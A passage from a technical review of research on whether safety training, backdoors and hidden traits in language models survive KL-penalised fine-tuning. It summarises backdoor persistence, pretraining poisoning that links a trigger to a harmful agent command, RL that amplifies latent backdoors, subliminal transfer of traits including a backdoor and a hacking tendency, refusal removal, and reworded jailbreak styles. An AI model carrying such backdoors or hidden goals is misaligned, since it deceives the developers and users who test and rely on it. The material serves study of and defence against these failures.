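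Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both FRPO and ordinary GRPO, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They chose Mistral partly because it had no built-in safeguards, so nearly all its safety would come from their training. To make the comparison fair, they tuned β so that the FRPO and GRPO versions ended about equally far from the original model.

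In their theory, the recommended λ is the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is the divergence over a whole response. The researchers instead used per-token divergences, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.3 nats. With a reward standard deviation of 0.07, this gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35, a range that includes the best value in their experiments, 0.2. This agreement is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because with whole-response divergences the recommended λ would be ten times smaller for responses of 100 tokens.

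The empirical comparison doesn't depend on that formula. The FRPO version kept more of its safety than the GRPO version when fine-tuned on either general instructions or school mathematics, and it still learned the new task. On mathematics, the Mistral version trained with FRPO improved from 48.7% to 56.2%, and the one trained with GRPO improved from 48.4% to 55.5%. Very early in fine-tuning, the GRPO version had the higher safety reward because it had been trained to maximize average reward. The FRPO version overtook it only as the models moved further from their starting points.

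Most of that fine-tuning was SFT without a KL penalty. In one further experiment, the researchers used GRPO to make the Mistral versions more helpful on 15,000 prompts, adjusting β so that each ended about the same distance from its own anchor. Every version became less safe. Responses grew longer and more detailed during training, including answers to harmful requests. Versions with a smaller λ in their safety training kept more safety and gained slightly less helpfulness.

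That experiment comes closest to showing how an anchor's earlier safety training affects what survives penalized fine-tuning. All the anchors came from one Mistral model and were trained for safety on the same prompts, and the later task and reward were identical. But β varied between runs, so the fine-tuning was not quite the same. The anchors also differed only in the method of safety training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an anchor has had much less safety training, or training on different kinds of harm.

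Among FRPO runs that kept the model helpful, those with a weaker KL penalty during *safety training* produced models that retained more safety after later fine-tuning. A strong penalty had kept training too close to the starting model to find a robust solution. The penalty strength (β) that a previous developer used can therefore affect how well a model's safeguards survive, but a later developer working from an undocumented anchor usually cannot determine β from the weights.

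## Do backdoors and hidden traits survive anchored fine-tuning?

A backdoored anchor can pass a developer's safety tests because the planted behaviour appears only when its trigger is present. Later training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors survived SFT, RLHF and adversarial training. A KL penalty's effect on a backdoor depends mainly on whether the trigger occurs in the fine-tuning prompts.

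### When the trigger never occurs in training

If no training prompt contains the trigger, neither the reward nor the KL penalty measures how the policy responds to it. Training can change the triggered behaviour only by updating weights that also affect responses to the training prompts, and nothing in the objective controls the direction of that change.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) approximates this side effect for a single step of clean SFT. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the clean data and h the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably shows the triggered behaviour. A step of size η changes the backdoor loss by about −η(g·h), so it strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposite directions.

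A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, so it may also limit this accidental weakening. The closest evidence comes from other methods of preventing forgetting. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned a backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and code. After ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time, and accuracy on an older task, judging film reviews, was 81%. Mixing in clean examples of the older task raised its accuracy to 88%, but the backdoor worked 100% of the time. Freezing some of the weights also kept the backdoor at 100%.

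### A backdoor from pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents linking a trigger to a harmful command. They then used SFT, DPO and GRPO on clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer.

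The table shows how often the model produced the harmful command when the trigger was present, averaged over three training runs. It covers the more persistent of the two triggers the researchers tested and the more effective of their two kinds of poisoned document.

| Model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
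| 0.6B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4B | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% | 92.7% |

The rate jumped at SFT because the pretrained models had not yet learned the chat format of the test, so they could not show the behaviour reliably. A developer who tested the 4B base model would have found a rate of 3.8% and badly underestimated the rate after SFT.

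Both later stages used an anchor: DPO was anchored to the SFT model with β = 0.2, and GRPO had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02. The SFT model already contained the backdoor, and the GRPO anchor presumably did too. The rates hardly changed in either stage, but the study has no comparison without a penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty had any effect on them. The clean prompts probably did not contain the trigger, in which case the penalty never measured the triggered behaviour.

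Larger models kept the backdoor much more often. The three runs at each size varied widely, from 1.5% to 25.7% for the 1.7B model and from 37% to 62% for the 4B model, but the trend held for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, though they tested no model larger than 4B. Their pipeline also had no mid-training stage, and adding one might change how much of the poison persists.

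The other trigger was far less persistent. After GRPO, it made the 4B model produce the command in 1.8% of responses, and at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. The researchers used this weaker trigger to test smaller doses of poison, with one run at each dose. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the final 4B model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run at 0.1%.

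### What it costs to remove a triggered behaviour

If the training prompts do include the trigger, the reward and the KL penalty both act on the triggered behaviour. Suppose the anchor responds to the trigger with the harmful behaviour 99% of the time, and the developer wants to reduce this to 1%. The odds of harmful to harmless must fall from 99 to 1 to 1 to 99, a factor of 9,801. By the closed-form optimum, the harmless response must then earn more reward than the harmful one by

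β ln 9,801 ≈ 9.2β

At β = 0.04 the required gap is about 0.37, which a reward between 0 and 1 can easily provide. At β = 0.5 the required gap is about 4.6, but the largest this reward allows is 1. A gap of 1 would divide the odds of harmful behavior by only exp(2), or 7.39, so the best policy would still behave harmfully 93% of the time. With this reward, the developer could reach 1% only if β were below about 0.11.

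All of this assumes that the reward penalizes the behaviour. If the harmful and harmless responses receive the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the behaviour at 99% for any positive β.

The required gap doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is, because the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. But rarity does make the change harder to see in the average divergence. Going from 99% to 1% adds 4.5 nats to the divergence on each prompt with the trigger, but only 0.0045 nats to the average if one prompt in a thousand contains it.

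Learning the harmless response can also be slow. If GRPO samples 16 responses to a prompt and each is harmful with probability 0.99, all 16 will be harmful 85% of the time, which leaves no harmless response to reinforce.

The reward can also favour the planted behaviour. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that made the model fetch answers from an outside server. The answers were correct, so the behaviour earned more reward than the model's own attempts. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B showed the behaviour on about 1% of held-out prompts with the trigger. After 220 steps of GRPO with β = 0.04 on clean data that included the trigger, the rate was about 30%. It remained at zero on prompts without the trigger.

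Under the closed form, a reward gap of only 0.15 is enough to produce a rise of this size at β = 0.04, provided the behaviour appears during training. In a related experiment without a trigger, GRPO did not amplify the behaviour when the starting model had seen fewer poisoned examples. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress planted behaviour that lowers the reward. This agrees with the calculation above, but they did not test it.

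### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

An anchor can also have a trait that nobody meant to give it. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they used a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not just numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student often named the owl as its favourite animal.

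The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain why. If the two models share a starting point, a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

The Fisher information matrix F gives a short version of the argument. Let v be the change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and u the change in the student's weights so far. For small changes, the divergence that the student is trying to reduce is

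average KL(teacher ‖ student) ≈ ½ (v − u)ᵀF(v − u)

The student begins at u = 0, where a training step of size η moves it by ηFv. The dot product of this step with v is η vᵀFv, which can't be negative, whatever the training prompts are. So the student moves towards the teacher as a whole, including the part of v that produces the trait. If the models started from different weights, no small v connects them, so the argument doesn't apply.

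In most experiments, though, the teacher has a special system prompt and unchanged weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Adding the vector changes the model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model, so a different model learns little about owls from the same numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which a bias corresponds to the same shift in outputs in two networks only if they began from nearly the same weights.

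Starting the student from a different model makes trait transfer less likely but does not rule it out. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer between base models did not require the same initial weights, pretraining data or architecture.

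Most of this research uses harmless preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) also transferred a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agentic task. The transfer was sensitive to the exact set-up. Feng and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment with a harmless trait, a backdoor that changed the language of the answer. It passed to students through number sequences when the researchers trained them with LoRA, but not when they trained all the students' weights.

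### Whether a KL penalty prevents the transfer

The approximation above suggests that a KL penalty helps only partly. Penalizing divergence from the starting model on the same data, with weight λ, adds (λ/2) uᵀFu to the loss. The best student then has u = v/(1 + λ) instead of u = v. With λ = 1, the student makes half of the teacher's change in both the trait and the task. If the developer later reduces λ to zero, the full change becomes optimal again.

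The penalty has worked better than this in language models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested liminal training, which adds a forward KL penalty to SFT. The penalty's weight is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then declines steadily to zero. The students were five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the teachers had prompts expressing love for an animal.

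On number sequences, ordinary SFT raised the average probability of naming the animal by 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. On worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the increases were 3.3 and 0.85 points. Liminal training reduced the students' average gain in mathematics accuracy only slightly, from 23.0 to 22.2 points. But results were weaker for two models. Llama-3-8B's accuracy gain shrank by 7.3 points, and Gemma-3-4B still acquired some of the preference, with a rise of 4.1 points instead of 13.3.

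Another experiment compared penalty schedules. GPT-4.1-nano wrote mathematics solutions in French, and a small Qwen model learned from them without any instruction to use French. The Qwen model then received questions in English.

| Training | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| SFT, no penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
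| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

A constant penalty prevented most of the mathematical learning, while a penalty applied only in the first pass allowed nearly all of it. However, French was plainly visible in every training example, so it is not a hidden trait.

The figures for French are also averages over the whole of training. This puts the late penalty at a disadvantage, because its average includes two passes with no penalty. Averaging could also make a method that only delays a trait look better than it is. Liminal training kept the French average at its starting level, so a large late rise is unlikely, but the remaining increase in Gemma's animal preference could be larger at the end of training than the average suggests.

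In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) observed that liminal training delayed the transfer in a much smaller network. Their teacher had learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match three extra outputs of the teacher, unrelated to digits, on images of random noise. It then recognized digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. With liminal training, it still reached 49%. The penalty slowed the transfer at first, but the transfer sped up as the penalty declined.

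Removing the part of each update that pointed towards the trait reduced accuracy to 10% without disturbing the intended training. The researchers needed labelled digits to do this, which is equivalent to already knowing the trait. They caution that their findings may not hold where higher-order effects, such as the curvature of the loss, dominate.

Other kinds of regularization can make the transfer stronger. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a large LoRA adapter on 10,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student did not acquire the preference without a penalty, but it named the cat in roughly 80% of its answers when training penalized the size of the adapter's weights. The researchers suggest that regularization favours simple changes to the model, and that a preference for one animal is a very simple one. One of their penalties reduced the student's update to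 little more than a single direction, which carried the preference.

They found a similar pattern in DPO. Their training pairs came from ordinary preference datasets, but they selected the pairs that the teacher would favour if prompted to love owls. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the students' preference for owls, and at β = 0.02 the students hardly acquired it.

These results don't directly contradict those of Yanagisawa and colleagues. A weight penalty doesn't measure the model's outputs, and β in DPO also changes how strongly each preference pair affects the loss. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait in each setting, while Yanagisawa and colleagues kept theirs fixed. Even so, a developer can't assume that a larger β gives more protection against hidden traits.

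### An anchor that already has the trait

In all of these experiments, the anchor or starting model had no special preference for owls, so a KL penalty pulled the student away from the trait. If the anchor already has the trait, the same penalty helps to preserve it.

Suppose a developer downloads an anchor with a hidden bias and trains it on data from a clean teacher. In the approximation above, v now represents the change that would remove the bias, and a penalty with λ = 1 allows only half of that change. The early penalty that protected a clean anchor with little downside would preserve the bias during the same part of training. None of these studies tested this case in subliminal learning, though DPO in Hu and colleagues' pipeline used an anchor that already contained the backdoor.

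The training log looks much the same in both situations. A developer who knew that an earlier checkpoint lacked the trait could anchor to that checkpoint, and the penalty would then favour removing the trait. Without the lineage, the developer may have no such checkpoint.

### Finding a trait without knowing what to look for

Egan and colleagues (October 2026) offer a way to search for a transmitted trait that nobody has identified. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a teacher passes on its trait about equally strongly through everything it writes, while the skills a student learns vary from task to task. The developer collects several datasets from the teacher and fine-tunes a separate copy of the starting model on each. Every run gives an update, the difference between the weights after and before training. The method then estimates the trait's direction as

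û ∝ S⁻¹ · (average update)

where S is the covariance matrix of the updates across datasets. If the trait and the skills vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each direction's average by its variance. For example, suppose a skill contributes 5 to the average update with a variance of 4, and the trait contributes 1 with a variance of 0.01. The skill dominates the plain average by 5 to 1. After the division, the skill has a weight of 1.25 and the trait 100, so the trait dominates by 80 to 1.

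To find out what the direction means, the developer moves the model's weights far along it and reads the model's answers. Egan and colleagues tried this with a Qwen2.5-7B model and ten kinds of data, including number sequences, lists of names, news summaries and code. Large changes made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Smaller changes removed the preference with almost no loss on the measured tasks. They had estimated each direction from nine datasets and tested it on a model trained on the tenth.

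STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result. The method could also miss a trait that is useful for the tasks, or one that the teacher passes on through only some of its data. The experiments covered only animal preferences. The researchers leave backdoors for future work, since a behaviour that depends on a trigger may not meet their assumption that traits transfer consistently.

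The method needs no information about the trait, but it needs the starting model's weights, varied outputs from the teacher and a fine-tuning run for each dataset. A developer could treat a suspicious anchor as the teacher, generate the datasets with it and fine-tune its parent model on them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that compares a student's LoRA update with directions for individual words in the base model, so it doesn't need the training data. Both methods require the model from which training began, and the publisher of an undocumented anchor may never have named that model.

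## What has happened to safety in released model families?

Developers usually release only the final checkpoint of a model's training. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI also released checkpoints from the intermediate stages. Besides their restoration experiment, Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on the same harmful requests, so we can follow the unsafe rate from stage to stage.

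### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The researchers used 436 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harmful request, and 1,200 from AILuminate, a broader safety benchmark. Each model answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the final answer safe or unsafe. They also scored the SORRY-Bench answers with that benchmark's own judge, a fine-tuned Mistral model that decides whether a response fulfils the request.

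| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
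| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. The RL-Zero models are trained from the base model with reinforcement learning on one kind of task or a mixture, without SFT or DPO.

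In the Instruct branch, SFT produced nearly all of the safety, and later training removed some of it. The unsafe rate on AILuminate almost doubled during DPO and rose slightly more during reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, the model gave 13 unsafe answers after SFT, 23 after DPO and 17 after reinforcement learning, which are small changes in absolute terms. The comparison with the base model is less exact, because the researchers gave the base model the requests as plain text to continue and used a chat format for the later stages.

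A user who has only the final Instruct checkpoint can measure its rates of 3.9% and 9.8%, but can't tell from them that an earlier checkpoint was about twice as safe on AILuminate. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty towards the final checkpoint will help preserve its higher AILuminate rate. Someone who knew about the training stages could instead anchor to the SFT checkpoint on harmful requests.

The RL-Zero models show that a short description of a training recipe is a poor guide to a model's safety. All five were trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, but their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% to 55.7%. The general version was less safe than the base model on both benchmarks.

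Models with very different training histories can also have similar rates. The RL-Zero model for instruction following had no SFT, yet its rates on both benchmarks are within 1.4 points of those of the Think model after SFT, according to the Claude judge. The second judge gives them clearly different rates, 18.1% and 34.9%, so the similarity depends on which judge labels the answers.

### How much safety measurements vary

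Latif and colleagues tested the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same settings. Its unsafe rates in the two runs were 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. Although the model was supposed to pick the most likely token every time, only 63% of its responses on SORRY-Bench and 55% on AILuminate were identical across runs. The apparent rise on SORRY-Bench from 3.0% for the SFT checkpoint to 3.9% for the final Instruct model is therefore no larger than the difference between two tests of one model. The five-point rise on AILuminate is much harder to dismiss, because the two runs on that benchmark differed by only 0.6 points.

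Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, made little difference to this checkpoint up to a value of 1. At 1.3 the unsafe rates rose to 8.3% and 14.1%. At 1.6 the second judge found that the model fulfilled no requests, but only because its text had become incoherent.

The same weights can also behave differently in different modes, so a KL penalty computed in one mode doesn't measure changes in the other. Qwen3 models let the user turn written reasoning on or off, and turning it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points at all four sizes tested, though the rise for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was not quite statistically significant.

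Training adds another source of variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints on SORRY-Bench. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data.

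Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of harmful requests fulfilled for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied by chance. After four passes through one dataset, Llama fulfilled 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so these figures reflect randomness in the answers as well as in the training. One fine-tuned Llama model refused a request to insult foreign students in one sample and complied in another.

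Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score of the Llama models in every comparison, though the ranges across seeds overlapped. It had no clear effect on the Mistral models. A developer who trained one model and tested it once could easily mistake a lucky seed for a successful defence.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which raised harmfulness far less than training on the original answers did. This fits the earlier findings on forgetting, though they did not measure KL divergence.

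It is also unclear which models the researchers started from. The paper describes them as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose names lack the "Instruct" label that both publishers use for their instruction-tuned versions. If the researchers used the linked checkpoints, part of the measured rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all, which would make the experiment weaker evidence of how fine-tuning removes safety training.

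### An audit of public fine-tunes

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited models that other people had fine-tuned and published, whereas controlled experiments usually involve models that the researchers trained themselves. Han and Takahashi filtered a census of public models by the quality of their documentation, then chose models by hand to cover a variety of tasks and training methods. The main set contained nine models in the Llama-3.2-1B family and five in the Qwen3-1.7B family, including the official instruct model in each. Smaller sets covered an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

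Some of the makers had deliberately trained on harmful examples or removed the model's refusals, so these models' averages cannot be used as estimates for public fine-tunes in general.

The audit used 15 benchmarks to score each model from 0 to 100 on four measures, with higher scores always better:

- *Safety* is the ability to resist harmful requests, including attempts to trick the model into complying.
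- *Cyber* is the ability to resist requests for help with cyberattacks.
- *Excess refusal* measures how often the model accepts harmless requests, some of which look risky.
- *General* is accuracy on questions that test knowledge and reasoning.

The next table gives the change in two of these scores compared with the official instruct model. The last column shows how far the weights of one middle layer differ from that model's weights.

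| Model and purpose | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B, pretrained | −17.5 | +3.5 | 18.3% |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO, content safety | −14.2 | −0.8 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC, function calling | −5.7 | −1.7 | 1.3% |
| code-instruct, programming | −3.1 | +12.6 | 18.3% |
| CyberXP_Agent, threat assessment | −2.0 | +10.3 | 3.8% |
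| Abliterated, refusals removed | −1.9 | −2.0 | 3.4% |
| APIGen-FC, function calling | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.9% |
| Vikhr-Instruct, general instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 | 2.4% |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder, programming | −13.5 | −9.0 | 1.9% |
| hh_harmful, harmful examples | −2.7 | −18.6 | 0.2% |
| DynaGuard, guardrail | +0.5 | −23.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC, tool use | +18.5 | −29.7 | 0.1% |

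The Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average, while the Qwen models gained 0.7. The Qwen average includes a loss of 13.5 points in one model and a gain of 18.5 in another. The model that gained 18.5 points also accepted far fewer harmless requests, so it had apparently become more reluctant in general. Results for the larger models were also inconsistent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tunes scored 1.4 points higher on safety than their instruct model, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen fine-tunes scored 2.3 points lower than theirs.

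We should be cautious about the safety scores. The Llama model whose maker tried to remove its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower on safety, so either the removal had little effect or the tests were not very sensitive to it. Han and Takahashi also gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, so the audit doesn't show how the models behave without that prompt.

The judging was noisy too. Three language models labelled each response and the majority decided, but all three agreed on only 22% of about 276,000 responses, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen at random between two labels. Some responses that the majority labelled as refusals began with instructions for an attack, and some labelled as compliance began with an apology and a refusal. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the sizes of the differences as only a rough guide. A loss of two or three points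 in a single model probably means little.

### Models compared with the wrong parent

The Llama average includes the pretrained model, which predates the instruct model's instruction and safety training. Han and Takahashi included it to see whether their repair method would work on it. Without it, the average safety loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

Two of the other models, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, also seem to have come from the pretrained model. Both differ from the instruct model by 18.3% in the measured layer, exactly as much as the pretrained model does. The model card *Llama 3.2 1B Aegis SFT DPO* and a hosting company's page for code-instruct, *llama 3.2 1b code instruct* (2025), both list pretrained Llama-3.2-1B as the starting point.

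Both models were safer than their actual parent, the pretrained model. Aegis-SFT-DPO scored 3.3 points higher on safety, and code-instruct scored 14.4 points higher. Code-instruct's gain is surprising because it was trained on programming exercises. Perhaps it had learned to follow instructions, including the system prompt's instruction to refuse unsafe requests.

If we leave out these two models and the pretrained one, the other five lose 0.9 points on average. Most of the loss attributed to fine-tuning in the Llama family therefore arises because the three excluded models never received safety training.

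Aegis-SFT-DPO shows how this could mislead a later developer. Its name and card suggest a model trained for safety, and the card describes SFT followed by DPO on a content-safety dataset, with 500 training samples. The anchor in DPO is normally the checkpoint from the preceding stage. Here that would be a pretrained model after brief SFT, which would lack the official instruct model's refusals, so the implicit penalty could not preserve them. A developer who took "Llama 3.2" in the name to mean Meta's safety-trained version would be wrong about the anchor.

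### A patch from a known relative

Han and Takahashi also tried to restore safety without further training. They derive a patch from the official instruct model, and it works on any model of the same architecture and family, regardless of how that model was later modified.

They first run the instruct model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal activations at the end of each prompt. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction v, which they scale to length one. In the version they emphasize, each layer has its own direction. They then change the matrices W that write each layer's results into the model's main stream of activations:

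W ← W + λ v (vᵀW)

For any input x, the patch multiplies the output's component along v, vᵀWx, by 1 + λ and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. At λ = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, this makes the layer's existing "harmful request" signal 20% stronger.

| Models | Safety, before and after | Average of four scores, before and after | Official instruct model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
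| Llama, 1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 36.1 → 38.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 43.3 → 46.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama, 8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 46.7 → 47.3 | 52.8 |
| Qwen, 27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 50.8 → 50.5 | 54.4 |

In the small Llama family, the patch raised the safety score above the official instruct model's 55.8. It recovered about 55% of the gap in the overall average for that family, 36% for the small Qwen family and 10% for the larger Llama family. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen models became safer, but their acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 7.6 points and their overall average fell slightly.

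The patch raised the overall average of five of the eight small Llama models by 1.1 to 6.5 points and lowered that of the other three by 1.1 to 2.0 points. The pretrained model gained 6.1 points, so a direction taken from the instruct model was useful even in the model that the instruct model was trained from. But for both small families, the average safety gain would have been a loss if the researchers had relied on certain judges alone. They also found the directions using other prompts from the same 15 benchmarks, which may have made the patch look more effective than it would be on unfamiliar requests.

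RESTA, an older method, makes an unsafe version of the instruct model, subtracts its weights from the original's, and adds a fraction of the difference to each fine-tuned model. In the small Llama family, it raised the overall average by 2.3 points, the same as the patch. Safety rose by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for the patch, but the models accepted slightly more of the harmless requests.

To use the patch, a developer needs to know a model's family but not the rest of its history. The family matters because the refusal directions of the small Llama and Qwen models were almost unrelated (cosine similarity of about −0.05). A developer could in principle patch an anchor before fine-tuning, so that the KL penalty would help keep the policy near the repaired behaviour. Han and Takahashi did not test this, and a patched anchor would need the same checks as any other.

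### How much depends on the starting model

Comparing starting models fairly requires fine-tuning them all in the same way. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) did this with four popular instruct models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA and three other parameter-efficient methods, all of which train only a small number of added parameters. The main training data were ordinary conversations.

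The researchers trained 264 models and discarded 29 that failed technically or could no longer hold a useful conversation. They gave the remaining models 330 harmful requests and used Llama Guard 2 to calculate the percentage of safe responses. The table shows the scores before fine-tuning, what each publisher had disclosed about safety training, and what happened after fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Safe responses at start | Disclosed safety training | Result of fine-tuning |
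|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 93.9% | Filtered pretraining data, then SFT and DPO for safety | Most consistent across methods |
| Gemma-7B-it | 92.1% | Safety considered when choosing SFT and RLHF data | Significant average decline |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | GRPO, with safety among the aims | Largest average improvement |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 55.2% | None | Most variable |

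Across all the fine-tuned models, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The starting models differed by almost 39 points, so the choice of starting model affected final safety far more than fine-tuning did on average.

Llama and Gemma both started with good safety scores, less than two points apart, but only Gemma showed a significant average decline. This agrees with Sabbaghi and colleagues' finding that anchors with similar safety scores can lose safety at different rates. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network responsible for safety may lie in more exposed layers in Gemma, though they did not test this explanation.

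The disclosures are at best a partial guide to the models' safety. Mistral's publisher described no safety training, and its model had by far the lowest starting score. But a developer could not have predicted Gemma's later decline from the brief statement about it, and Qwen's improvement would have been equally hard to predict. With only four models, which differ in many other ways, we can't tell how much their safety training contributed to these results.

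The fine-tuning method also affected safety. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which train artificial input vectors, tended to reduce safety. LoRA and IA³, which adjust calculations inside the network, usually preserved or slightly improved it. The number of training passes, the learning rate and the choice between the two conversation datasets made little difference.

### Do a parent's weaknesses carry over?

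The study by Taraghi and colleagues suggests that a general lack of safety often carries over to a model's descendants, since fine-tuning on ordinary conversations seldom closed the large safety gaps between starting models. It's less clear whether descendants inherit a parent's *specific* weaknesses, such as a phrasing that gets past its refusals.

In their audit, Han and Takahashi extracted a refusal direction separately from each fine-tuned model and compared it with the official instruct model's. The cosine similarity was 0.86 to 1.00 for the five small Llama models that appear to descend from the instruct model, but only 0.18 to 0.41 for the pretrained model and the two models apparently trained from it. This gives some indirect evidence that fine-tuned models keep much of the internal mechanism their parent uses to recognize requests it should refuse.

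An attacker who learned to interfere with this mechanism in a public parent model might therefore be able to do the same in its descendants. Han and Takahashi warn that reversing their patch could weaken refusals, but they did not test whether attacks transfer from parent to descendant. Models with similar refusal directions can still behave differently. Sushi-Coder scored 13.5 points lower on safety than its parent, although their refusal directions had a similarity of 0.97.

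Latif and colleagues made a more direct comparison by rewording the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fulfilled 28% of the original requests, but 94% when they were reworded to persuade it through misrepresentation, the style to which it was most vulnerable. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model derived from it, fulfilled 39% of the original requests and no more than 59% in any style. VibeThinker was therefore less safe on the original requests but much less vulnerable to misrepresentation. Part of the drop in vulnerability may be spurious, because VibeThinker often failed to reach a final answer in other tests.

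Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which comes from another family, was also most vulnerable to misrepresentation, fulfilling 94% of those requests. A weakness shared by a parent and its descendant may therefore be common to small models in general. To show that the weakness was inherited, researchers would need to find that attacks developed on a parent work better on its descendants than on unrelated models of similar size and ability.

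### What these audits can show about KL penalties

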